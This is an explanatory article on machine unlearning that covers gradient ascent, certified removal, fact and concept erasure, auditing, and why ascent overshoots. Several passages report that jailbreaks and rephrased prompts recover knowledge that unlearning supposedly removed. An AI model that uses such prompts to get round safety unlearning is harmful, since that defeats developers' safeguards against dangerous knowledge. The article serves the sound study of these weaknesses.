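# Removing learned information from a model by reversing gradients, and certifying that it is gone

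## What a model learns and why someone would reverse it

Machine unlearning removes something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The target may be the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's photographs, or a body of knowledge, such as how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the name and proposed that systems that learn from data should also be able to forget it on request. One family of techniques does this by running training in reverse. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit its data better, so adjusting them in the opposite direction should make the model fit that data less well.

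### The training step and its reversal

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them using a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is on given data. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its usual loss adds up −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the next digit of someone's phone number a probability of 0.9, that digit adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. A model with a very low loss on a passage can more or less recite it.

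The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(w), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, and η is the step size, a small number that the person running the training chooses. Suppose a toy model has a single weight and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2(w − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Real training repeats this step over many small batches of data.

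Gradient ascent is the same step with its sign flipped, and with the loss measured only on the data that someone wants forgotten:

w ← w + η ∇L(w)

The toy weight now moves from w = 1 to w = 0.6, and the loss rises to 5.76. In a language model, the same step makes the true next token less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, describe their method as "simply negating the original training objective", so anyone who can train a model already has the code for it.

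A flipped step does not exactly undo an ordinary one, even in the toy model. After the ordinary step from 1 to 1.4, the gradient is −3.2, so a flipped step leads back to 1.08 instead of 1. The discrepancy is far larger in a real network, because training took each step from the weights at that moment, and many later steps on other data built on the result. Gradient ascent starts from the finished weights and makes the model fit the chosen data worse, which is different from restoring the weights the model would have had without that data.

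### Where the information sits

A network calculates many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, layer by layer between its input and its output. It calculates new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed once training ends.

A network that reads handwritten postcodes receives an image of a 5 as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Early layers turn the grid into numbers that are large wherever there is a stroke or a curve. Later layers combine those into numbers that are large when, for example, a flat bar sits on top of an open bowl. These numbers are called activations, and the pattern of activations that a 5 produces is the network's representation of a 5. Different people's 5s produce similar patterns, which is how the network can read handwriting it was not trained on.

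Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained a digit-reading network twice from the same random seed, once with the 5s in the training data and once without them. They compared the filters, small grids of weights that scan the image for a particular shape. Some filters had specialised in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were identical, so at least part of what the network had learned about 5s was stored in particular filters.

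A language model seldom stores a single fact in one place. The gradient has an entry for every weight, so training on one sentence about one person can shift a vast number of weights, each by a tiny amount. Training on a sentence about something else shifts many of the same weights. The weights that help to complete this person's address also help to complete other addresses and to produce grammatical English, so there is no row to delete, as there would be in a database. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe an "entanglement of knowledge" and argue that it makes it hard to predict how a removal will affect the model's other knowledge.

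Someone who wants to reverse something a model has learned can target the weights or the representation. A negation step is any update that reverses a learned change, and gradient ascent is the simplest kind. Another kind subtracts the entire change that an earlier round of training made to the weights. A third trains a small classifier to detect some property in the hidden activations, then reverses the classifier's gradient so that the network learns to make the property undetectable.

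### What should go and what should stay

Every removal divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence someone wants gone, and a retain set, which is everything else. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The unlearned model is the result of applying a removal procedure to the original model. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) define the goal as an unlearned model that is as it would be if the forget set "had never been used in training".

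That is a subtler target than making the model fail on the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten celebrities and chose 100 pictures of one of them as the forget set. The retrained model, which was not trained on those pictures, got only 15.3% of them wrong, because other pictures of the same person remained in its training data. On a similar task with everyday objects and animals, the figure was 19.3%. An unlearned model that got all 100 pictures wrong would have forgotten more than the retrained model, and its unusual errors could reveal which pictures someone had asked to delete. When they removed every picture of a person, the retrained model got 100% of those pictures wrong, because it had never learned that the person was a possible answer.

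The forget set is harder to draw up when the target is knowledge. A fact may appear in thousands of documents, in different words, and nobody may have a list of them. Practitioners therefore use a list of facts or a sample of texts to stand in for the whole set. They can still describe the retrained model, but they may be unable to build it.

### Reasons for removal

Privacy law gave the field much of its early motive. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which shares its origin with the European Union's regulation of the same name (GDPR), entitles people to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists exceptions to this right in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, including cases where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression, public health or legal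 claims.

Deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a chatbot that generated the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. In 2021 it became the first AI system sued under the Personal Information Protection Act.

At the end of 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a regulator that finds unlawful processing may order a company to erase part of the training data. If that is impossible, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. In weighing proportionality, it may consider alternatives such as retraining. The EDPB also mentions techniques that "attempt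 to remove or suppress personal data" among the measures that could help people exercise their rights once a model is in use, although removal and suppression have very different outcomes for the person concerned.

Concern about faulty training data predates chatbots. Cao and Yang studied malware detectors and spam filters, whose training data attackers can tamper with. Someone might sign up as a crowdsourcing worker and label legitimate emails as spam. In one attack they cite, mislabelling 3% of the training data significantly reduced detection. Once the operators find the polluted samples, they need the detector to behave as if it had never been trained on them. Data can also be faulty by accident. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had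 deleted the search from his history.

The newest reason is to remove hazardous knowledge. A developer may want a model that cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon or break into a power grid, however they phrase the request. Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can achieve this on its own. They consider privacy its most viable use because privacy requests concern specific, identifiable data. A model may rebuild a dangerous capability, however, from harmless knowledge that the developer wants to keep. For example, a model that has unlearned one synthesis route still retains general chemistry knowledge. This objection applies even if a method deletes the forget set perfectly, so it concerns what any removal method can achieve.

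### Why not simply retrain

Retraining on the retain set solves the deletion problem because it produces new weights without using the forget set, so they cannot contain anything learned from it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this the trivial solution, which ignores the old model and satisfies their definition of removal exactly. They object to the computation it takes, since each new request may require training from scratch again.

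Methods that avoid retraining exist because retraining takes so much time and computation, even for small systems. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to forget one polluted sample took more than a day on a real dataset, and the detector stayed vulnerable in the meantime. Cao and Yang's method removed the sample's influence in less than a second. For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, Jang and colleagues estimated that gradient ascent took about 1/3,500,000 of the computation needed for retraining. They removed 32 passages of 200 tokens each and went over them about eleven times, for a total of some 70,000 tokens, whereas training a language model from scratch means processing hundreds of billions. Models have grown enormously since then, and Zhang and colleagues still describe retraining as expensive and often impractical.

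### How the methods arrived

Cao and Yang's shortcut relied on sums, because many older learning algorithms depend on their training data only through a small number of them. A simple spam filter, for example, uses counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, not a record of which message contributed which word. To forget a message, the system subtracts its contribution from the sums and recalculates the model, which removes the message's influence quickly and completely. Deep networks keep no such sums, and Golatkar and colleagues noted that the earlier unlearning methods did not carry over to them.

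Golatkar and colleagues tried the negative gradient on deep networks as a baseline for their own method, which adds carefully shaped noise to the weights. The baseline had little effect on the 100 celebrity pictures, and the network still classified all of them correctly. When the forget set was every picture of one person, the baseline appeared to work very well, with 100% error on the forgotten pictures and the same error on test pictures as the retrained model. But the network relearned the person very quickly, so they concluded that very little information had left the weights.

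In 2019 Guo and colleagues introduced certified removal, a proof that the unlearned model is indistinguishable, within stated limits, from one that never saw the deleted example. Their mechanism covered linear classifiers, which are far simpler than deep networks. In 2022 Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to language models. In one demonstration, a model had memorised a publisher's list of office addresses and, given the start, could complete it word for word. After unlearning, it reproduced about 3% of the rest.

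### Removed or only suppressed

A drop from 100% to 3% measures only what the model produces, and its weights may still hold the information. To show this, Golatkar and colleagues included a deliberately crude method in their comparison. They deleted only the few weights in the network's last layer that produce the score for one person. The network could no longer name that person, so its error on the forgotten pictures was 100%, the same as the retrained model's. Its error on test pictures was 18.2%, against 18.4% for the retrained model. The two networks are nearly the same by these measures, although the retrained one was never trained on the person's pictures and the other still holds nearly everything it learned from them. This is an example of suppression, in which a model stops showing information that its weights still hold.

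The problem persists in larger models. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models could appear to have forgotten facts on standard tests, yet still reveal them when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Even as a maximum, that rate is far too high for anyone who has promised a deletion. So when a model stops giving the old answer after a negation step, the step may have only suppressed the information rather than removed it.

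## Deciding what "removed" will mean

Researchers use "removed" in three senses, so anyone planning a removal has to decide what would count as success before choosing a method. The thing removed can be data, as when a company promises to delete a customer's records. It can be a fact, as when a developer wants a model to lose a date or a recipe, wherever it appeared in the training data. Or it can be a concept in the network's hidden activations, as when someone wants a hiring tool to ignore gender. Each sense has its own mathematical definition, and a model can satisfy one while failing the others.

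### Deleting data

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because the starting weights are random and the order of the examples usually is too. A definition of deletion therefore has to compare all the models that a removal procedure might produce with all the models that training without the data might produce.

Guo and colleagues write A for the training algorithm, D for the training data, x for the example to delete and M for the removal procedure, which receives the trained model A(D) together with D and x. The procedure performs ε-certified removal if, for every training set D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models,

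e^−ε ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The top of the fraction is the probability that the unlearned model falls in T, and the bottom is the probability that the retrained model does. T can be any collection of models, such as all those that give a certain phone number a probability above one half. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal for every T, as happens when removal is done by retraining. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by up to about 10%.

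This version allows no exceptions, however rare. Guo and colleagues also define a looser one, with a small allowance δ:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Roughly, δ is the chance that the stricter bound fails. If retraining produces a model in T 1% of the time, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, then unlearning can produce a model in T at most 1.106% of the time.

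The size of ε is easier to judge as a bet. An observer receives a model and has to decide whether it is an unlearned model, whose original training included x, or one trained without x from the start. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε when δ is 0. Starting from even odds, the observer can therefore become at most this confident that the training data included x:

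e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

That is 73% when ε is 1 and 52.5% when ε is 0.1. At ε = 5 it is 99.3%, so a certificate with that value guarantees very little. The bound limits only what the model adds to an observer's existing knowledge. Someone who was already 90% sure could become 96% sure at ε = 1.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is a problem when training is deterministic, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples. Retraining then has only one possible result, so a difference in even the last decimal place distinguishes the two models. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) therefore compares the unlearned model with one that went through the same training and unlearning stages but without x in the data. Its guarantee covers one particular request instead of every possible one, and does not directly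 extend to a series of requests.

The definition in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows both comparisons. It requires only that some reference algorithm, working without the forget set, produces nearly the same distribution of models as the unlearning procedure. Even a procedure that discards the weights and outputs random numbers meets this definition with ε = 0, because its output does not depend on the forget set. A certificate of this kind therefore needs a separate measurement of how well the model still works.

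### Why close weights are not enough

An unlearned model can have weights very near those of the retrained model and still reveal that the removed example was in its training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by its own weight and adds up the results. In its training data, the first example has the input (1, 0, 0, …) and the target 1, the second has (0, 1, 0, …) and the target 2, and so on. Only the seventh example has a non-zero seventh input, so only that example can move the seventh weight. If training starts from zero, the weight stays at exactly 0 without the seventh example and moves towards 7 with it, so even a tiny non-zero weight shows that the example was used.

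Suppose that a removal procedure shrinks this weight to 0.001. The resulting model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero can be certain that the seventh example was in the training data. In the definition, let T be the set of models with a non-zero seventh weight. Retraining never produces a model in T and the removal procedure always does, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Certified methods add enough random noise to hide such traces.

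### How deletion relates to differential privacy

Guo and colleagues modelled their definition on differential privacy, an older standard for calculations on personal data. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every set T and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example,

e^−ε ≤ P(A(D) ∈ T) / P(A(D′) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

Differential privacy is sufficient for ε-certified removal. A model trained with a differentially private algorithm is already nearly indistinguishable from one trained without any given example, so a company can meet a request to delete that example by leaving the model unchanged.

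Removal does not require differential privacy, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It stores every example in full, so it is not differentially private. Yet deleting an example from its list produces exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, so removal takes one quick step and ε is 0.

The difference matters because most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, even when ε is large. Differential privacy has to protect every example before anyone knows which ones people will ask to delete, whereas unlearning starts from a particular request. Koloskova and colleagues describe the forget set as private and the retain set as public, so a removal procedure can use the retain set freely to repair the model.

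A privacy guarantee for single examples also weakens when the forget set is large, because ε grows in proportion to the number of examples. If a model is trained with ε = 0.1 per example, the guarantee for a customer with 100 records is only ε = 10. That would allow an observer who starts at even odds on whether the customer's records were used to become 99.995% sure.

### Removing a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training data reflected this. Someone trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning procedure to both. If the procedure removes the fact, the two models' weights differ only by chance, as the weights from two runs in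 the same world would, and nothing in them helps anyone work out the year.

Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The condition is

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent. If two years are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is correct. If the best possible method of guessing the year from the weights were right three times in four, the weights would still contain at least about 0.19 bits of information about it.

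A model that has learned to refuse the question fails this test as long as its weights hold the answer. A model that always gives the wrong year also fails. Using gradient ascent to make "1948" very improbable may produce a model that reliably picks 1949 when offered the two years, and anyone who knows about the unlearning can then infer the right answer. On a question with two equally plausible answers, successful removal should bring accuracy to 50%, because 0% would reveal as much as 100%.

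Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model with a little general knowledge can tell that the WHO is not a million years old, and nobody would want to remove that knowledge. The condition therefore suits dates and names better than skills. Their evaluation leaves out capabilities such as coding because it is hard to divide a skill into facts that cannot be inferred from one another.

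The condition may also be stricter than safety requires. Deeb and Roger accept that making dangerous information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they point out that this is difficult to assess, and that researchers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around their safeguards. Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for billions of weights, so they estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

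### Removing a concept from a representation

A concept in this sense is a property of the input, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Let C be the concept and h the hidden activations at a chosen layer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use the term "guardedness" for the state in which no classifier of a stated kind can predict C from h any better than a classifier that ignores h. If V is the set of allowed classifiers and L the loss, the condition is

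min over f in V of E[L(f(h), C)] = min over constants b of E[L(b, C)]

E means the average over inputs. If 60% of the biographies describe men, the best constant answer gives "man" a probability of 60%. The concept counts as removed when no classifier in V achieves a lower loss than this constant answer.

Whether information counts as removed depends on the choice of V. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations. Belrose and colleagues prove that all linear classifiers fail exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. Suppose one activation is always 0 for men's biographies, and is −1 for half of women's biographies and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear classifier can't use this activation to tell them apart, but a classifier that squares it first can label every biography correctly.

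A stronger standard is I(h; C) = 0, which means that no classifier can extract any information about C from h. This standard is too easy to meet on its own because, as *MUtE* (2026) points out, a function that maps every input to the same constant satisfies it while destroying the representation. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, therefore also require h to keep as much information about the original activations as independence from C allows. Even then, some useful information may be lost. For example, if most of the nurses in a dataset are women, a representation that preserves people's professions also reveals something about their gender.

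Testing with classifiers cannot establish that a representation is independent of a concept C. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in an encrypted form that no practical classifier could decode. Simai and colleagues prove that a representation meets their standard if it is independent of C and a decoder that also receives C can reconstruct the original activations exactly. But their proof assumes this independence, and they do not guarantee that training on a finite dataset will achieve it. A claim to have removed a concept should therefore name the layer and the kind of classifier that failed to detect it.

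### Meeting one standard and missing another

Even retraining, the strictest form of data deletion, can leave a model able to produce the deleted content. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows this. The researchers trained language models and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. Some passages remained in the data as near-duplicates or as shorter fragments in other documents. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted text that overlapped only partly with a passage, the figure fell to about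 1%.

The same applies to facts. Deleting one article about the WHO satisfies the definition of data deletion for that article, but the retrained model will still learn the founding year if other documents give it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that widening the forget set can remove too much. Someone who wants to remove Spiderman from an image model could delete the copyrighted pictures but miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but would remove far more than intended.

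A model can also lose a fact but still show signs of having been trained on the document that contained it. The article about the WHO contains many sentences besides the one with the year. If the model assigns those sentences unusually high probability, membership inference may reveal that the article was in the training data, even though the weights hold nothing about the year. Conversely, Deeb and Roger point out that membership inference does not measure whether a model knows a particular fact, so a good result on it gives little assurance to a developer worried about misuse.

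Removing a concept from one layer does not remove it from the network. In the example with the squared activation, the next layer may square the activation itself, and a linear classifier could then read the concept there. Belrose and colleagues erase a concept from each layer in turn because every erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately to the original network may therefore leave some of the concept behind.

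Unreadable activations do not show that a fact has left the weights either. Deeb and Roger cite RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs the activations in some layers when a prompt is harmful. Probes on RMU models score poorly, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Conversely, deleting a few biographies or one date from the weights will hardly stop a language model from representing gender in its activations.

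The standard for removal should depend on its purpose. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from the training set, Bogen and colleagues think that blocking the model's outputs would probably not be enough. If the law covers only what a model produces, blocking outputs may be enough. A developer worried about weapons needs the fact itself removed from the model, and proof that one particular document has been removed helps little.

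### Proving a deletion to someone else

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company cannot prove it deleted a customer's data by handing over its model's weights. The same weights can come from training with or without that data. A training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, so a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 moves a weight as far as one with gradients of 1 and 5, since both average 3. A company with a full record of its training could look up every step that used the customer's data and search the remaining data for a batch with nearly the same effect. It could then present the old model, unchanged, as one trained without that customer's data.

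Thudi and colleagues call this forging and demonstrate it on standard models and datasets. They compare it to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When a friend asks for a brick back, the builder returns an identical one from someone else and leaves the castle unchanged.

A training log does not solve the problem. An inspector can rerun each logged step to check that it produces the next set of weights, but must allow for small rounding differences between computers, and a forged step can fit within that allowance. Such logs were designed to expose thieves who have only the finished model, but here the company under suspicion wrote the log.

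Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about the algorithm it ran. Their argument rules out any definition based only on the final weights, but not the definition of Guo and colleagues, which concerns the procedure and everything it might produce. Forging is a different procedure from honest retraining because a company needs the deleted data to search for batches that imitate it. But a mathematical certificate holds only if someone ran the certified algorithm, and the weights cannot prove that. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a particular program produced a particular result. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise treats comparisons with a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

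Repeated runs can at least expose a false claim. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, start with a pool of candidate batches. In each run they add a random half of the pool to the training data, train a model and unlearn those batches. They then use the unlearned model to guess which batches it had been trained on. If they guess reliably better than chance, they can calculate a minimum value for ε.

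Methods with a proof had very small minimums. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, the minimum was often above 50, which would let the observer in the bet described earlier become practically certain. A minimum above the value promised in a certificate refutes the certificate, but a lower one does not prove it right, because a better guesser might still succeed. The auditor also has to run the company's training and unlearning code many times, which a customer who has only the finished model cannot do.

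## Raising the loss on the data to be forgotten

Gradient ascent needs only the trained model and the forget set. We write F(w) for the loss on the forget set and R(w) for the loss on the retain set. Each ascent step adds η ∇F(w) to the weights w, where η is the step size.

A one-number model shows how well this can work and how it goes wrong. The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training finds the number w that minimizes the total loss, which is the sum of ½(w − x)² over the data points x. The minimum is at the mean, w = 4. Without the 10, w would be 2.

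The gradient of the loss on the 10 is w − 10, which is −6 at the start. With a step size of 1/3, one ascent step gives 4 + (1/3)(−6) = 2, exactly the retrained model. This is no coincidence. Deleting a point x from n points shifts their mean by (mean − x)/(n − 1), so a step size of 1/(n − 1) is always right for this model. (In larger models the Newton step does a similar job, using the curvature of the retain loss to set the update.)

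The trouble comes with the next step:

| Ascent steps | w | Loss on the 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 56.9 |
| 3 | −4.22 | 101.1 |

Every step multiplies the distance between w and 10 by 4/3, so the updates grow as the model gets worse. The loss should have stopped at 32, but there is no way to tell that from the loss alone. Squared error has no upper limit, and neither does a language model's −log p, which keeps growing as p approaches 0.

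### Adding descent on the retain set

Ascent on its own takes no account of the data that should stay. Many methods therefore combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, and look for the weights that minimise

R(w) − ρF(w)

The weighting coefficient ρ sets the strength of the ascent. In the one-number model, the minimum is at w = (6 − 10ρ)/(3 − ρ), which is 1.72 when ρ is 0.1, 0.4 when ρ is 0.5 and −2 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 3 or more, there is no minimum and w diverges. Only ρ = 0 gives the right answer of 2, and that means training on the retain set with no ascent.

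*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives the same result for linear regression in general. Any positive ρ produces a model that differs from the retrained one, unless the retrained model fits the forget set perfectly. The paper also gives an exact formula for the difference, which grows with ρ and with the retrained model's error on the forget set.

People use ascent anyway because training on the retain set alone does little to make a deep network forget. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that once a network fits the forget set well, further training on the retain set hardly changes its predictions on the forget set. Ascent does change them, and practitioners try to keep its steps small. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, uses a smaller step size for ascent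 than for descent, which amounts to choosing a ρ below 1. That slows the overshoot, but the combined loss still has its minimum in the wrong place, so someone has to stop the run before it gets there.

### The missing stopping point

The loss on the forgotten data should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model. Nobody knows that level without retraining, a difficulty Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. The problem is harder because each example has its own target.

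Some targets are barely above the current loss. In a plain-language account of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe a language model that has to forget the Harry Potter books, which include the sentence "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model never trained on Harry Potter might predict this sentence about equally well, having learned from other novels. A sentence full of invented names would have a much higher target, but ascent raises the loss on both sentences.

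Georgiev and colleagues tracked images while running SCRUB, a popular method that combines ascent and descent. For each image, they measured how plausibly the unlearned models' output could have come from a retrained model. The images reached their best match at different times, and for many the match then worsened, so no single stopping time suited them all.

To isolate the cause, they also used the procedure to train the original model to match the retrained models' actual outputs. The resulting model came close to the retrained models with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Fine-tuning can evidently reach a good model from the original weights when it has a target to match. This was only a diagnostic test, since anyone who has a retrained model doesn't need to unlearn.

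Even a model with the right average forget loss can differ from one retrained without the forgotten data. Zhao and colleagues removed every image of one digit from a network that reads handwriting. Four gradient-based methods all produced models with a forget loss of about 4.4 that got none of the forgotten images right. But the average difference between their raw output scores on those images and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509, depending on the method.

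### When one step is enough

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single gradient ascent step of the right size can work for a classifier as well as for a mean. The paper's models sort inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The simplest is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the input's features and answers with the sign of that sum. The sum multiplied by the correct label is called the margin, and it is positive when the answer is right.

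If the data allow a classifier to get every example right, long training with a standard loss turns the weights towards one particular direction. It is the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here xᵢ is the input and yᵢ its label. The solution always has the form

w = a₁y₁x₁ + a₂y₂x₂ + …

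where each coefficient aᵢ is zero or positive, and is zero unless the example's margin is exactly 1. The finished weights are therefore a sum with one term for each example. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's term, and the right step size subtracts all of it.

Suppose three inputs, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are all labelled 1. The smallest weights that give each a margin of 1 are (1, 1, 1). To forget the third input, we can take an ascent step of the right size on its loss, which subtracts (0, 0, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 0). Retraining on the other two inputs gives the same weights.

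This works so well because the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. If they overlap, removing one example should also change the remaining coefficients, but subtracting a single term leaves them as they were. Melamed and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs have lengths close to 1 and are almost orthogonal. For a linear classifier with m training examples, no dot product may exceed 0.025/m, which is 0.000025 for 1,000 examples.

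This requirement is strict. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, so even random inputs would need more than a billion numbers each to meet it. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has only 36 million, and photographs resemble each other far more than random numbers do. The method may still work with more overlap than the proof allows.

Melamed and colleagues extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Only the weights going into the hidden layer are trained. A small change in these weights can switch a unit on or off for some retained input, which would alter the terms in the sum. They prove that a tiny correction restores the original pattern, but the proof requires a limit on overlap that also shrinks as the number of hidden units grows. The result covers several forgotten examples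 at once if each gets its own step size. For data drawn from two well-behaved clusters, they prove that the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

Their standard of success is weaker than certified removal, although it also uses the letters ε and δ. It applies the conditions that define the smallest-weights solution, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, to the retained examples alone. An unlearned model passes if its weights point in nearly the same direction as some weights that approximately satisfy those conditions. ε and δ limit the errors in the conditions, and τ limits the difference in direction.

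A linear classifier has only one exact solution, so a model that meets the criterion is close to the retrained one. A network can have many solutions, and retraining might end at a different one, so Melamed and colleagues call their criterion a necessary condition for success. The criterion also doesn't limit what an observer could infer from the weights, because even a very small remaining trace of an example can reveal that it was in the training data. The paper leaves the link with membership inference to future work.

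The step size also matters in practice. In an experiment with a small network trained on ten examples of 1,000 numbers each, steps much shorter or longer than the calculated one left the network clearly further from meeting the conditions. The calculation also assumes that training has already brought the model close to its final direction, which people rarely check for a large network.

### When forgotten and retained data overlap

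Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, study data that are far from orthogonal, starting with a forget set chosen at random from the training data. This is roughly what a company faces when a random selection of customers asks for deletion. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so they are no different from fresh test data to it. The chance that its accuracy on a random forget set of size |F| differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most

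2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. So if it gets 93% of test images right, it should also get about 93% of the forgotten images right. Driving this figure towards zero moves the model away from the retrained one, and probably damages the classifier for similar images that nobody asked to delete. The lemma still allows some ascent, because the original model usually does better on its training data than on test data, so its forget loss should rise a little. For ten examples, the bound exceeds 1 and is no help.

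A harder question is whether ascent even moves in the right direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues answer it with a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. A group of examples shares one input coordinate that no other example uses, and a positive weight w on that coordinate classifies the whole group correctly. Each example in the group adds e^(−w) to the loss. Training minimises the average loss plus a regularization term (λ/2)w², which discourages large weights. If s is the group's share of the training data, the best weight satisfies

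w = (s/λ) e^(−w)

The solution is w = W(s/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z. The weight w increases with the group's share s. For ascent with descent, the objective is the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. The same formula then holds with s equal to the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

Suppose there are 100 retained examples, 98 of them in the group, and 49 forgotten examples, all in the group. Let λ be 0.1.

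| Model | s | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 147/149 | 1.737 |
| Retrained | 98/100 | 1.733 |
| Ascent with descent | 98/100 − 49/49 = −0.02 | −0.259 |

Deleting the 49 examples should change almost nothing, because the 98 retained examples in the group show the same pattern. The original model is only 0.004 away from the retrained one, so leaving it alone would have been far better than using ascent with descent. That method moves the weight past its retrained value almost at once and continues until the weight is negative, where the model misclassifies all 98 retained examples.

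The averages make each forgotten example count about twice as much as a retained one, but reducing that weighting isn't enough to fix the problem. Even if each forgotten example counts only a tenth as much as a retained one, the model's weight settles at 1.700, which is further from 1.733 than the original model's weight was.

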